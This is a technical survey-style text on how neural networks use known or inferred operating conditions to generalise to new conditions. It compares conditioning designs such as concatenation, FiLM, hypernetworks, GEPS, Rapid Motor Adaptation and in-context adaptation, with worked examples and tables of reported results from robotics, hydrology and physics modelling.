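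For new conditions, Gupta and colleagues assume that there are two classes and that the inputs in each follow a normal distribution. Unlabelled recordings from a new speed may then form two clusters, but the training conditions are needed to tell which is healthy and which is faulty. Gupta and colleagues prove that an algorithm can make optimal predictions if the new condition is closer to some training condition than to any training condition with its two classes swapped.

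Suppose that in training, healthy gearboxes have an average vibration strength of 2 and faulty ones 6, with equal spreads and equal numbers. If a new speed raises these averages to 5 and 9, they are closer to the original arrangement than to the swapped one (healthy 6, faulty 2), and the theorem applies. But a fault might weaken the vibration at the new speed, so that healthy gearboxes average 7 and faulty ones 3. These averages are closer to the swapped arrangement, so matching the new data to the training data would label the healthy gearboxes faulty. More unlabelled recordings would locate the clusters more precisely but would not correct this mistake.

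### Context as a label for training cases

A context variable can also improve predictions by identifying which machine the data came from. If each training machine has a different combination of context values, a network can learn a separate response for each combination without learning how the values affect the machine. Similarly, a network trained on climate records can use the steadily rising carbon dioxide level to infer the date.

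Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2024), in *On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models*, tested this with 108 groundwater wells in Germany. Their networks predicted weekly water levels from rainfall, temperature, humidity and the time of year. Some also received 18 fixed features of each well's surroundings, such as soil, land cover and climate. Others received 18 random digits per well, which distinguished the wells but had no physical meaning. Another version received nine statistics computed from each well's past water levels.

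The researchers tested each network on later years at the training wells and on wells left out of training. They later found that a coding error had matched fixed features to the wrong wells in the training samples for the tests on left-out wells. The table gives the scores from their *Corrigendum to “On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models”* (2025). A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average level.

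| Fixed inputs for each well | Known wells | New wells |
|---|---|---|
| 18 features of the surroundings | 0.821 | 0.711 |
| 18 random numbers | 0.822 | 0.687 |
| 9 statistics of past water levels | 0.823 | 0.800 |
| None | 0.735 | 0.732 |

Random numbers helped as much as real features at known wells. They satisfied the third criterion there, because a code that identifies a well adds information about its water level. The code is meaningless at a new well, and the networks with random numbers did worse there than those with no fixed inputs. The real features of the surroundings did not help at new wells either. Networks that used them scored slightly lower than those without fixed inputs, although the difference was small compared with the variation between training runs.

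The statistics of past water levels did carry over to new wells. They describe how the well itself behaves, whereas soil and land cover are only indirect evidence of that. But they require years of measurements from the well, so this version cannot predict levels where there are no records.

The number of wells was small, and the network processed the fixed features separately from the weather, which may have made those features harder to use. *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?* (Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz, 2025) repeated the comparison on river flow in 531 US catchments, the areas of land that drain into a river, with a standard network that processes both kinds of input together. Adding 27 features of the land improved predictions considerably in known catchments but only slightly in new ones. Replacing these features with averages and standard deviations of the local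 weather gave nearly the same scores. Much of their benefit therefore did not depend on information about the land.

The researchers then changed the features to test whether the network had learned what the features meant. They chose 63 catchments where losing forest should increase river flow, halved the forest cover in the network's inputs and reduced two related measures of vegetation by 18%. Each prediction came from a network that had not been trained on that catchment. Predicted flow rose by 6.9% on average, as expected, but it fell in 43% of the catchments. Just two of the five training runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted a statistically significant increase.

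## Ways of feeding a known condition into the network

Suppose the engineers install a sensor that measures c, the inertia of the machinery attached to the motor. They train the torque network on accelerations x and inertias c between 0 and 3, then attach machinery with c = 5. The correct torque is still c·x, but whether the network outputs it depends partly on how the engineers feed c into it.

### Joining the condition to the inputs

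The most common design is concatenation, which simply adds c to the list of inputs. A first layer of ReLU units then computes

h = max(0, W·x + V·c + b)

where W, V and b are learned. The term V·c does not depend on x, so changing c only shifts the point at which each unit switches on. The network has to build the product c·x out of many such shifted pieces. It can do this accurately within the trained range, but not far outside it.

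For example, let x and c rise together, so that both equal t and the true torque is t². As t grows, a ReLU network's output eventually follows a straight line. If the network fitted the training data perfectly and then followed the tangent at t = 3, it would output 6t − 9. That is 21 at t = 5, where the true torque is 25, and 51 at t = 10, where the true torque is 100.

Errors can also appear when only c leaves the trained range. The torques for x = 1 and x = 2 differ by c, so the gap between them keeps growing as c rises. A ReLU network has a maximum steepness, so its outputs for these two accelerations can differ by only a fixed amount. If that amount is 3, the largest gap in the training data, then at c = 5 the network must be wrong by at least 1 for at least one of the two accelerations.

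### Scaling and shifting the features

Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) uses c to rescale and shift the signals inside the network:

h′ = g(c)·h + b(c)

Here h is a feature, the output of one unit in a hidden layer. Small additional networks compute each feature's scale g and shift b from c.

With h = x, g(c) = c and b(c) = 0, this layer gives the correct torque at every acceleration and inertia. The network that computes g only has to learn a straight line, which ReLU networks extrapolate well. But the training data do not determine g(5), so the trained layer may still be wrong at c = 5. If the torque were c²·x instead, a ReLU network for g would probably fall short of the curve, as the concatenated network does.

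Using FiLM at several layers can make the output grow too fast. Suppose two layers each multiply the signal by g(c), and training has made g(c) equal to √c up to c = 3, so that the two together multiply by c. If g then continues along its tangent, the combined scale is

c + (c − 3)²/12

This is 5.3 at c = 5, 14.1 at c = 10 and about 91 at c = 30. With more layers, the output can grow as a higher power of c.

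### Generating weights from the condition

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. For the motor, it would only need to output a single weight w(c) = c, which the main network multiplies by x. Generating all the weights of a larger network from c takes a lot of computation, because a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs alone has 65,536 weights.

Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, reduced this cost with the Decision Adapter. An adapter is a small network inserted between two layers of a main network. Their design works as follows:

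1. The main network computes features h from the state, such as a robot's joint angles.
2. A hypernetwork H turns the context c into the adapter's weights, H(c).
3. The adapter A processes the features, and the network adds the result to the originals: h′ = h + A(h; H(c)).
4. The next layer of the main network receives h′.

Language researchers often train a separate adapter for each task, but a new condition would then have none. A shared hypernetwork can produce an adapter for any value of c. The Decision Adapter can also learn to reproduce cGate, an earlier design that multiplies each feature by a number computed from the context, as FiLM does. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) also uses generated adapters but estimates the context from past steps.

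### Designs that need a recording from the new condition

Some designs learn a context vector for each environment instead of measuring c. CoDA, short for context-informed dynamics adaptation, adds a correction to all the shared weights θ:

θ_e = θ + V·c_e

Here c_e is the vector for environment e, and V is a shared matrix that turns it into a change to every weight. Kassaï Koupaï, Mifsut Benet and colleagues (2024), in *GEPS*, proposed a cheaper correction for each layer:

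W_e = W + A·diag(c_e)·B

The matrix diag(c_e) has the entries of c_e on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If c_e has eight entries, A has eight columns and B has eight rows, so the correction has rank at most eight. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, A and B together contain 4,096 numbers, while CoDA's matrix contains 524,288. In one comparison with eight-entry vectors, the GEPS network had 4 million parameters and the CoDA network had 35 million.

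Neither method is zero-shot, because for a new environment the training program freezes the shared weights and adjusts c_e until the network fits a recording from that environment. Engineers would have to run the gearbox at 3000 rpm before the network could predict its behaviour at that speed. If they set c_e from a speed sensor instead, the same formula would allow zero-shot use.

| Design | What the context changes | What a new condition must supply |
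|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | Where the first layer's units switch on | The value of c |
| FiLM | Scale and shift of each feature | The value of c |
| Hypernetwork | Weights of a layer or adapter | The value of c |
| CoDA | All weights | A recording to fit the context vector |
| GEPS | A low-rank part of each layer's weights | A recording to fit the context vector |

Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues tested both methods on four physical systems whose coefficients or driving forces varied between environments. They gave each method one recording from every new environment, then tested it on 32 others. The table shows errors relative to the true values; 0 is perfect, and a model that always outputs zero would score 1.

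| System | CoDA, trained environments | GEPS, trained environments | CoDA, new environments | GEPS, new environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.217 | 0.208 | 0.662 | 0.508 |
| Reacting chemicals (Gray-Scott) | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| Shock waves (Burgers) | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.053 |
| Turbulent flow (Kolmogorov) | 0.402 | 0.294 | 0.634 | 0.510 |

GEPS had lower average errors throughout, but its error on the shock waves was about 20 times larger in new environments than in those it was trained on. Fitting the context vector to a recording therefore doesn't ensure that the shared weights suit the new environment.

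The researchers also trained ordinary networks on the chemicals and the shock waves, giving them only the starting state and no context vector. As the number of training environments rose from 4 to 1,024, GEPS continued to improve but these networks stopped improving, as one would expect when a necessary input is missing.

### New arrangements of familiar values

In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) predicted the motion of a simulated robot over ground with patches of high friction. Each friction field had three patches with random positions, sizes and strengths. They trained on 60 runs across 12 fields and tested on 6 new ones.

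The context was the local friction, which the model looked up on a map of the terrain at the position it had just predicted. The researchers avoided concatenation because they wanted to guarantee that the model would remain stable when connected to the robot's controller. A constant context, such as the weight of a load, does not fade when the other inputs do, so adding it to the inputs can break that guarantee. They used multiplication instead:

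y = A(c)·z

Here z is a set of features computed without the context c, and A(c) is a matrix whose norm cannot exceed a fixed limit. The context can therefore rescale and mix the features but cannot make the output arbitrarily large.

A fit score of 100% is perfect, and 0% is no better than predicting each run's average. On the new fields, the model scored 86.6% with context and 42.2% without it. The scores on the trained fields were almost the same, at 87.0% and 42.4%. Giving the model without context 15 times as many parameters did not help, and its score on new fields stayed between 37% and 41%.

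This is strong evidence that context helped with new fields, but it does not test extrapolation, because the new fields came from the same random process as the training fields and mostly rearranged familiar friction values. The model also needed an accurate map of each new field.

In *Conditional What-If Generation for Radio Access Network Energy*, Wardakhan, Alberi-Morel and colleagues (2026) trained networks to generate 12-hour records of the power that mobile-phone base stations use, given the equipment and the traffic. To test unseen combinations of the two, they removed all training records with traffic load above 50% for eight groups of equipment. The networks still trained on those groups at lower traffic and on other groups at high traffic.

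All three of their models received the context, but they used it differently. The first, an existing generator called TimeWeaver, used it as an input at every time step. The second also predicted each group's average power μ and spread σ from its equipment and used them to rescale the generated record z, roughly as

y = μ(equipment) + σ(equipment)·z

This applies the same scaling and shifting as FiLM, but to the output. The third model first predicted power from both equipment and traffic, then generated only the remaining variation. The table gives the median error in watts. Consumption across the 41 groups in the first three tests averaged about 280 watts.

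| Test | Context as input | Scale and level predicted from equipment | Separate power prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment with many training records | 10.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Equipment with one training record | 16.7 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Equipment with no training records | 17.1 | 45.9 | 14.1 |
| Familiar equipment, high traffic withheld | 15.5 | 12.1 | 9.2 |

Predicting the scale and level from the equipment more than halved the error on equipment in the training data but nearly tripled it on new equipment. For some new groups, the generated record had a plausible shape but the wrong overall level. The model may have learned the level of each training group without learning how the equipment determines it, much as the groundwater networks used random codes to identify wells.

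Separate power prediction worked best when high traffic was withheld from training. Wardakhan and colleagues suggest this is because its estimate of the level can change with traffic, while the second model uses the same level and spread for a group at all traffic loads. The third model also had safeguards against relying on a station's identity, which the researchers randomly hid during training. On new equipment, though, TimeWeaver did better on a score that also assesses the predicted range of outcomes.

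A single 15-minute power reading from the new equipment cut the third model's error from 14.1 to 8.7 watts. The model used the reading to correct its overall level, without changing its weights. This is still few-shot adaptation, because someone has to switch on the equipment and measure its power.

### Values beyond the trained range

Adriaens, Bainier and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulated Constrained Autoencoders for Context-Dependent Manifold Learning*, tested contexts up to 50% beyond the trained range. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The researchers used two simulated systems:

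- A pendulum with 16 joint angles, 12 of which depend on the other four. The context is the lengths of four links, between 0.35 and 0.65 metres in training.
- Lorenz96, a ring of 36 variables that carries travelling waves. The context is the strength of the force driving it. Within the trained range, the pattern changes from eight waves to seven.

The paper compares plain autoencoders with constrained ones, in which reconstructing an output again leaves it unchanged. It proposes a constrained autoencoder in which the context sets the biases and the slopes of the activation functions. Only the slopes have fixed limits. The table shows the average error in reconstructed velocities over ten training runs.

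| Network | Pendulum, in range | Pendulum, 50% beyond | Lorenz96, in range | Lorenz96, 50% beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no context | 2.25 | 4.25 | 18.6 | 18.1 |
| Plain, concatenation | 0.88 | 1.59 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| Plain, FiLM | 0.35 | 0.78 | 2.8 | 273.9 |
| Constrained, no context | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Constrained, concatenation | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Constrained, context sets slopes and biases | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

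On Lorenz96, FiLM greatly improved the plain autoencoder within the trained range but made it about 15 times worse at 50% beyond it. With FiLM, the error had already doubled at 10% beyond the range. The constrained network without context had almost the same error at every distance, and the plain one did no worse outside the trained range than inside it, so the data had probably not become much harder to reconstruct. The failure must have come mainly from FiLM's response to the new context values. The FiLM network computed its scales as linear functions of the context at several layers, so their product could grow quickly. The results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 474.

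On the pendulum, FiLM still did much better than the plain autoencoder without context. The design with slopes and biases had the lowest velocity error in every column, but its advantage shrank outside the training range. Inside the range, its error on the pendulum was about a quarter that of the constrained network without context, and at 50% beyond the range it was about half.

Adriaens and colleagues proved that in their design, repeating the reconstruction does not change the result in any context, including untrained ones. This does not guarantee that the first reconstruction is accurate. They also found that scaling was not essential to the benefit. When the context set only the biases, the velocity error on the pendulum was 0.067, compared with 0.059 for the full design. When the context set only the slopes, three of the ten runs failed to train.

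### Policies that receive the context

A network that chooses actions may need the context even more than one that only predicts. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the same action leads to a reward of 10 in one context and 1 in another. A policy without the context must choose the same action in both. The paper also proves that a policy optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the policy receives the context.

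The context is sometimes unnecessary. Beukman and colleagues consider an agent that must reach a target area whose position depends on the context. If the possible areas overlap, an agent that doesn't know the context can always go to the overlap and lose little. If they are far apart, it has to visit them one after another until it finds the right one.

*Contextualize Me* studies such cases with a collection of test environments that Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021) introduced in *CARL*. The collection adds adjustable properties, such as gravity, friction and mass, to established simulated control tasks, a video game and an RNA design task. The version in *Contextualize Me* has 145 such properties, 99% of which affect how the system moves.

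An agent trained only on the standard pendulum coped well with new starting angles, but poorly with many changes to gravity or the pendulum's length. Training on varied conditions did not fully solve the problem. In a pole-balancing task, one agent trained on poles of 64 different lengths without being told the length, and a specialist trained on each length. The general agent completed around 40% fewer runs than the specialists.

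They then gave agents the context by concatenation. On a simulated walker moving through fluids of varying viscosity, this made learning faster and more stable and reduced failures in testing. Adding only the viscosity worked better than adding every property of the environment, including those that never changed. On a pendulum of varying length, adding the context did not meaningfully change average performance. Agents with the context did better at some unseen lengths, but the agent without it did far better at others.

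Beukman and colleagues report that their Decision Adapter generalised better than concatenation and other earlier designs in several environments, and that irrelevant context variables harmed it less than several alternatives. Their main score averages reward over the whole range of test contexts, so a high score could come from good performance on context values used in training, on new values, or on both.

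### World models with context

*Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) reports results separately for conditions inside and outside the trained range. It uses Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model, which is a network that predicts how the agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. The agent then improves its policy by practising in runs the world model generates.

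They compared three agents, all of which trained on 100 random contexts. The first did not receive the context. The second received it by concatenation with each observation. In the third, the context entered the world model's prediction at every step:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, c)

Here h and z are two parts of the model's internal state and a is the action. The policy and the parts of the model that predict images and rewards also received c.

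The tests used a two-legged walker and a cart that balances a pole. The agents received either camera images or direct measurements of the state. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 1 matches an expert trained for a similar context.

| Test | No context, inside | Concatenation, inside | Context in world model, inside | No context, outside | Concatenation, outside | Context in world model, outside |
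|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, images, pole length varies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Cart, images, length and gravity vary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Walker, measurements, motor strength varies | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Walker, measurements, strength and gravity vary | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Walker, images, strength and gravity vary | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

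With the cart, all three agents scored 1.00 inside the trained range. Outside it, putting the context in the world model doubled the score when pole length varied, to 0.37, which is still poor. With the walker, the agent with the context in its world model had the highest score inside the range in all three tests, but the highest score outside it in only one. When the agents received measurements and both strength and gravity varied, the agent with the best score inside the range had the worst score outside it.

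The world models' generated images suggest why concatenation did less well with the pole. When the true pole was longer than any in training, the concatenation model drew the longest pole from training, while the model that received the context c at every step added pixels to the end of that pole. The concatenation model receives the context only together with an observation, so its internal state has to carry the context through the generated run. Prasanna and colleagues think this state, which uses a fixed set of discrete values, could not represent a length outside the trained range.

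### Which designs gained on new conditions

Context helped most clearly with new conditions in Meroi and colleagues' friction fields, where the values were familiar and only their arrangement was new. Setting slopes and biases from the context still helped beyond the trained range, though less than within it. Putting the context in the world model helped with longer poles but not consistently with the walker. Concatenation helped with the walker in fluid and with the plain autoencoders, but not with the constrained autoencoders.

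FiLM on Lorenz96 and the prediction of scale and level from radio equipment both fitted trained conditions better than simpler alternatives but did worse on new ones. In both, the context directly controlled the size of a signal or output, so a wrong response to an unfamiliar context could cause a large error. The successful friction model also multiplied features by a function of the context, but it limited the size of the multiplier. Repeating the Lorenz96 test with limits on FiLM's scales would show whether that difference matters. However, a network with a bounded multiplier could not output the correct torque c·x for arbitrarily large c.

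## Inferring a hidden operating condition from recent data

Many machines have no sensor for an important operating condition. A robot, for example, can measure its own speed but usually not the friction of the floor. Friction affects how the speed changes, so a network can infer it from recent data.

Suppose a body slides at speed v, and friction slows it according to

dv/dt = −c·v

where c is the hidden context variable. After t seconds the speed is v₀ · exp(−c·t), where v₀ is the starting speed. If the speed falls from 10 to 8 metres per second in one second, c must be ln(10/8), or about 0.223. The predicted speed after three seconds is then 10 · exp(−0.223 · 3), which is 5.12.

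### Conditions that have to be probed

A body at rest gives no information about c, because it stays at rest whatever the friction is. Someone has to push it first.

Recent readings give little information about c if the body is slow or is watched only briefly. If the speed sensor has a typical error of 0.1 metres per second, the readings of 10 and 8 give c with a typical error of about 0.016. For a body that starts at 1 metre per second, the typical error is 0.16, nearly as large as c itself. Watching the fast body for only a tenth of a second gives a typical error of 0.14.

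Other quantities cannot be inferred however long the body slides. In this example, c is a friction coefficient k divided by the mass m. A body with twice the mass and twice the friction coefficient slows down in exactly the same way, so coasting identifies the ratio k/m but neither k nor m. The ratio is enough to predict how the body coasts, but a controller that has to speed the body up also needs the mass. A force of 10 newtons adds 10 metres per second each second to a 1 kg body and only 5 to a 2 kg body, so one such push would be enough to distinguish them.

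### Estimating the physical parameters

The most direct method is online system identification, which means estimating a system's physical parameters while it runs. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, did this with two networks, both trained in a simulator:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that receives the state and the true parameters, which vary from run to run.
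2. The policy runs under many parameter values, and the researchers store short histories of its states and actions.
3. A second network learns to predict the true parameters from a history.
4. The policy runs again with the predicted parameters as its input, while the simulator keeps using the true ones. The second network then trains on the old and new histories together.
5. The researchers repeat step 4 a few times.

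In use, the second network estimates the parameters from the last three time steps, and the policy acts on the estimate.

Without step 4, the system did much worse than a policy given the true parameters. Every stored history came from a policy that had the correct values. In use, the first wrong estimate caused movements unlike any in those histories, which led to more wrong estimates. After three to five rounds of training on data that included mistaken estimates, the system did almost as well as with the true parameters.

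The estimator could also track a change during a run. A simulated one-legged robot hopped along a track with a friction coefficient of 0.9, except between 20 and 30 metres, where the friction differed. The robot did about as well when its policy received the estimated friction as when it received the true value, and sometimes better. It did worse when the policy kept receiving 0.9.

Yu and colleagues then tested a cart that swings up a pole. They trained the policy on poles 0.2 to 0.8 metres long and tested it on poles 0.8 to 1.4 metres long with heavier weights attached. The policy did significantly better with estimated parameters than with the true ones. They suggest that the estimates changed over time in a way that switched the policy between behaviours it already had. The policy had also never received a length of 1.4 metres as input during training, so giving it the true length did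 not guarantee a good response.

### Estimating only what the policy needs

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method that adapts a four-legged robot to its operating condition without estimating each parameter. The method trains the robot in a simulator in two phases. In the first, a small network compresses 17 numbers that describe the condition, including the load, the friction and the strength of each motor, into eight. The policy learns to walk with these eight numbers as extra inputs. The 17 numbers are privileged information, because the simulator can supply them and the real robot cannot.

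The second phase trains a context encoder, a network that estimates the condition from recent observations. It learns to output the same eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. The encoder starts with random weights, and its own estimates guide the simulated robot during training, so the histories include plenty of stumbling, for the same reason as step 4 above.

If two parameters have the same effect on the robot's movement, the encoder can combine them in the eight numbers and never has to separate them. Kumar and colleagues compared this design with several others in simulation. The test ranges were slightly wider than the training ranges, and conditions changed about once a second.

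| Information about the condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Eight numbers computed from the true condition | 76.2% |
| Eight numbers estimated from history | 73.5% |
| None, with training across varied conditions | 62.4% |
| Estimates of the physical parameters | 56.5% |
| Eight numbers optimised in trial runs | 41.7% |

Estimating the physical parameters gave a lower success rate than using no estimate. The trial runs used 40,000 samples, and the condition kept changing before the method could adapt.

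With plastic on its feet, the real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. It also carried loads of up to 12 kg, although the loads in training went no higher than 6 kg. These tests typically used only five runs per setting.

### Training the encoder and the policy together

A context encoder can learn from the policy's objective. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* compares two encoders. One learns to help predict the next state, then stays fixed while the policy trains. The other trains jointly with the policy, so it keeps information that helps choose actions. In the table, a score of 0 matches random actions and a score of 1 matches an agent trained only at the standard setting.

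| Task and hidden condition | Separate, inside range | Joint, inside range | Separate, outside range | Joint, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole, time between steps | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Pendulum, length | 0.47 | 1.01 | −0.48 | −0.03 |
| Car on a hill, engine power | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 | −0.12 |
| Four-legged robot, body mass | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.06 |

Joint training did better on three of the four tasks and worse on the car. On the pendulum, it still did no better than random actions when the length was outside the trained range. That test was severe, with lengths from 0.01 to 10 metres after training on lengths from 0.07 to 1.58 metres.

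For the pendulum and the car, a simple model could recover the true condition more accurately from the output of the encoder whose policy scored lower. An encoder can therefore describe the condition well without helping the policy to act.

A practical drawback of Rapid Motor Adaptation is that users must stop the first phase and choose one version of the policy before they can train the encoder. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) merged the phases in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*. In SPARC, an expert policy learns with access to the true condition while a context encoder learns to match the expert's changing internal summary of it. A second policy, which drives during training, uses the encoder's estimate of that summary and shares the expert's other weights.

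They tested it in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. An algorithm ranked about 500 cars by how unusual they were in features such as mass, width and type of drive. The policies trained on the most ordinary 80% and then drove the remaining 100 or so. The table gives the share of these unseen cars that completed a lap, followed by their average lap time relative to the game's own driver. A car that failed to finish counts as 2.0.

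| Input in use | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2%, 1.064 | 81.9%, 1.175 | 100%, 0.956 |
| Observation and history | 92.6%, 1.083 | 86.7%, 1.120 | 99.3%, 0.955 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 97.1%, 1.056 | 78.0%, 1.300 | 100%, 0.967 |
| SPARC | 98.1%, 1.049 | 89.0%, 1.120 | 100%, 0.963 |
| True car features, no history | 90.9%, 1.135 | 89.6%, 1.118 | 85.3%, 1.135 |

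SPARC completed the most laps overall, but some margins were small. On Grand Valley it beat Rapid Motor Adaptation by about one car. On the Nürburgring its lap times were nearly the same as those of the policy that simply received the history. On the rallycross track, a policy with neither history nor car features was faster. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

Grooten and colleagues think SPARC beat Rapid Motor Adaptation because SPARC's encoder learned from many successive versions of the expert, while Rapid Motor Adaptation's encoder could overfit to one. The policy given the true features was the fastest on all three tracks with familiar cars, but the worst on two of them with unfamiliar cars. As with the long pole, giving a policy true values from outside the training data could harm its performance.

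Another test varied one car's power and mass by up to 25% in training and up to 50% in testing. SPARC completed laps in 99.9% of the settings outside the trained range, compared with 99.2% for Rapid Motor Adaptation, which struggled with light, powerful cars. Even the policy without history reached 98.8%, so this test left little room for improvement.

### Why the weights can stay fixed

These methods use data from the new condition without changing any weights. For example, the formula c = ln(v₀/v₁)/t gives the rate c at which an object's speed decays, where v₀ is its initial speed and v₁ is its speed after t seconds. The formula is the same on ice and on sand, and only the measured speeds differ. Training finds weights that perform this kind of calculation, with the new data as inputs. Retraining in the new condition would take more data and time, and a robot might fall over in the meantime.

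A network with fixed weights also applies the same calculation under every condition, and that calculation may not suit a new one. Suppose the body meets air resistance that grows with the square of its speed. It could still slow from 10 to 8 in the first second, and the formula would still return 0.223. The predicted speed after ten seconds would be 1.1, while the true speed would be 2.9.

The same approach can extend a robot policy that someone else has trained. *SplitAdapter* (2026) estimates the load and the robot's own dynamics separately from recent history, then feeds both estimates into a frozen humanoid policy through FiLM layers. *RoboAda* (2026) instead changes a frozen policy's commands so that the robot's current body makes the movement the policy planned. In tests on simulated robot arms, it improved five policies under every physical change tested.

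### Sequence models that adapt in context

A sequence model, such as a Transformer, is a network that processes a series of inputs. It can take the history directly and output an action or a prediction without separately estimating the condition. Researchers call this in-context adaptation.

*RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) uses this kind of inference to fly quadrotors, drones with four propellers. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then trained a single network with a memory to imitate all the policies. The network has 2,084 parameters and flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kg. Nine of the ten lay within the training distribution on properties such as the ratio of thrust to weight, so much of the result is due to broad training coverage. The network never has to output physical parameters, and often needs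 only a ratio between them. If a pilot switches it on in mid-air, it has to test how the drone responds before it can stabilise the flight.

*LocoFormer* (2025), which uses long histories to control walking robots, reports that training for broad coverage takes far more computation than training a specialist policy, and that people had to design the range of training tasks by hand.

Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Adapt*, tested whether a world model can infer unseen combinations of rules. An agent moves around a grid where hidden rules change what its commands do. One rule turns every command by 90 degrees, and another adds a wind that blows the agent south. The model was trained on nine rules, one at a time, and tested on ten unseen pairs. Its context consisted of records of random moves, each containing the command and images from before and after the move. The model predicted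 31.6% of other moves correctly without context and 69.3% with 256 records.

The researchers then altered the records to find out what the model was using. They also measured how often a planner that relied on the model's predictions reached its goal.

| Context (256 records unless stated) | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Right rules, same map | 69.1% | 42.3% |
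| Right rules, different map | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rules, same map | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Right rules, commands reassigned between records | 40.2% | 7.4% |
| One record repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |

The model predicted just as well with records from a different map, so it was using the rules rather than just recognising the map. Records made under the wrong rules led to worse predictions than no records at all. Repeating one record helped little because the copies added no information about other commands or places.

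Overall accuracy can rise even as accuracy falls on the cases where the unseen rule applies. In a separate experiment, that rule was a gate that blocked horizontal movement in even-numbered rows. The model had trained on similar gates in odd-numbered rows and in columns. With 256 records, its overall accuracy rose from 66.8% to 87.3%, but its accuracy on moves that the gate should have blocked fell from 52.6% to 0.4%. Those moves made up 507 of the 4,096 in the test, which means accuracy on the rest must have risen from about 69% to over 99%. The model had correctly inferred how the agent normally moves, but it predicted that the agent would pass through the gate.

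More training did not reliably help with unseen pairs either. In five of six runs, the model's error on them rose late in training while its error on familiar rules kept falling.

Context helped somewhat beyond the trained range. The model was trained with forces scaled by 2 or 3 in either direction, then tested at a scale of 4. Its accuracy at picking the correct next image from 64 candidates rose from 11.7% without context to 32.9% with 256 records as context.

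### Examples from the wrong equation

*In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure* (Li, Zahr and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to solving equations. A solver that needs little compute produces a rough solution, and a Transformer corrects it to match a precise solver. The context is up to five pairs of rough and precise solutions to the same equation from other starting points or times. The weights stay fixed, but someone has to compute the precise solutions in the context, so this is not zero-shot transfer.

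The table shows average errors on two kinds of unseen equations. Conservation laws describe how a quantity such as traffic density moves, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation produces irregular waves.

| Solution | Conservation laws | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Rough solution, uncorrected | 39.33% | 29.23% |
| Corrected with one example | 3.88% | 9.37% |
| Corrected with five examples | 3.66% | 4.39% |
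| Corrected with five examples from another equation | 11.52% | 52.10% |

The wrong examples came from the same kind of equation with different coefficients. For conservation laws, the network still improved the rough solution a lot when given these examples, which means that much of what it had learned applied to all of those laws. For the irregular waves, the wrong examples led the network to make the rough solution worse.

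The unseen equations had new coefficients drawn from the same intervals as the training coefficients, so the main results concern interpolation. Li and colleagues also tested coefficients slightly outside those intervals, where the errors were 4.39% for conservation laws and 4.63% for the waves. The rough wave solutions had an error of 17.70% there, lower than inside the intervals, so the network removed 74% of their error, compared with 85% inside. In an earlier test on simpler equations, Liu, Erichson and colleagues (2023) reported that in-context learning could handle even forms of equation absent from training (*Does In-Context Operator Learning Generalize to Domain-Shifted Settings?*).

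### When the history misleads

A run starts with no history, so the first actions cannot depend on an estimate. A longer history averages out sensor noise but makes the estimate slower to follow a change. Suppose the sliding body moves from a floor with c = 0.2 to one with c = 1. When half of the history comes from each floor, the formula returns 0.6, which is wrong for both. If the body keeps switching between the two floors, each time after half the length of the history, the estimate stays at 0.6 and is always wrong. Kumar and colleagues use an encoder that takes half a second of history and updates its estimate ten times a second, while the policy acts a hundred times a second. They argue that this is fast enough because real conditions change relatively rarely.

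Different conditions can also produce the same recent data. A body that slows from 10 to 8 metres per second in one second might be losing a fifth of its speed each second to friction, or 2 metres per second each second as it coasts up a slope. After three seconds, its speed would be 5.12 metres per second with friction and 4 on the slope. A reading after two seconds would help to distinguish them if the sensor is accurate enough to tell 6.4 from 6.

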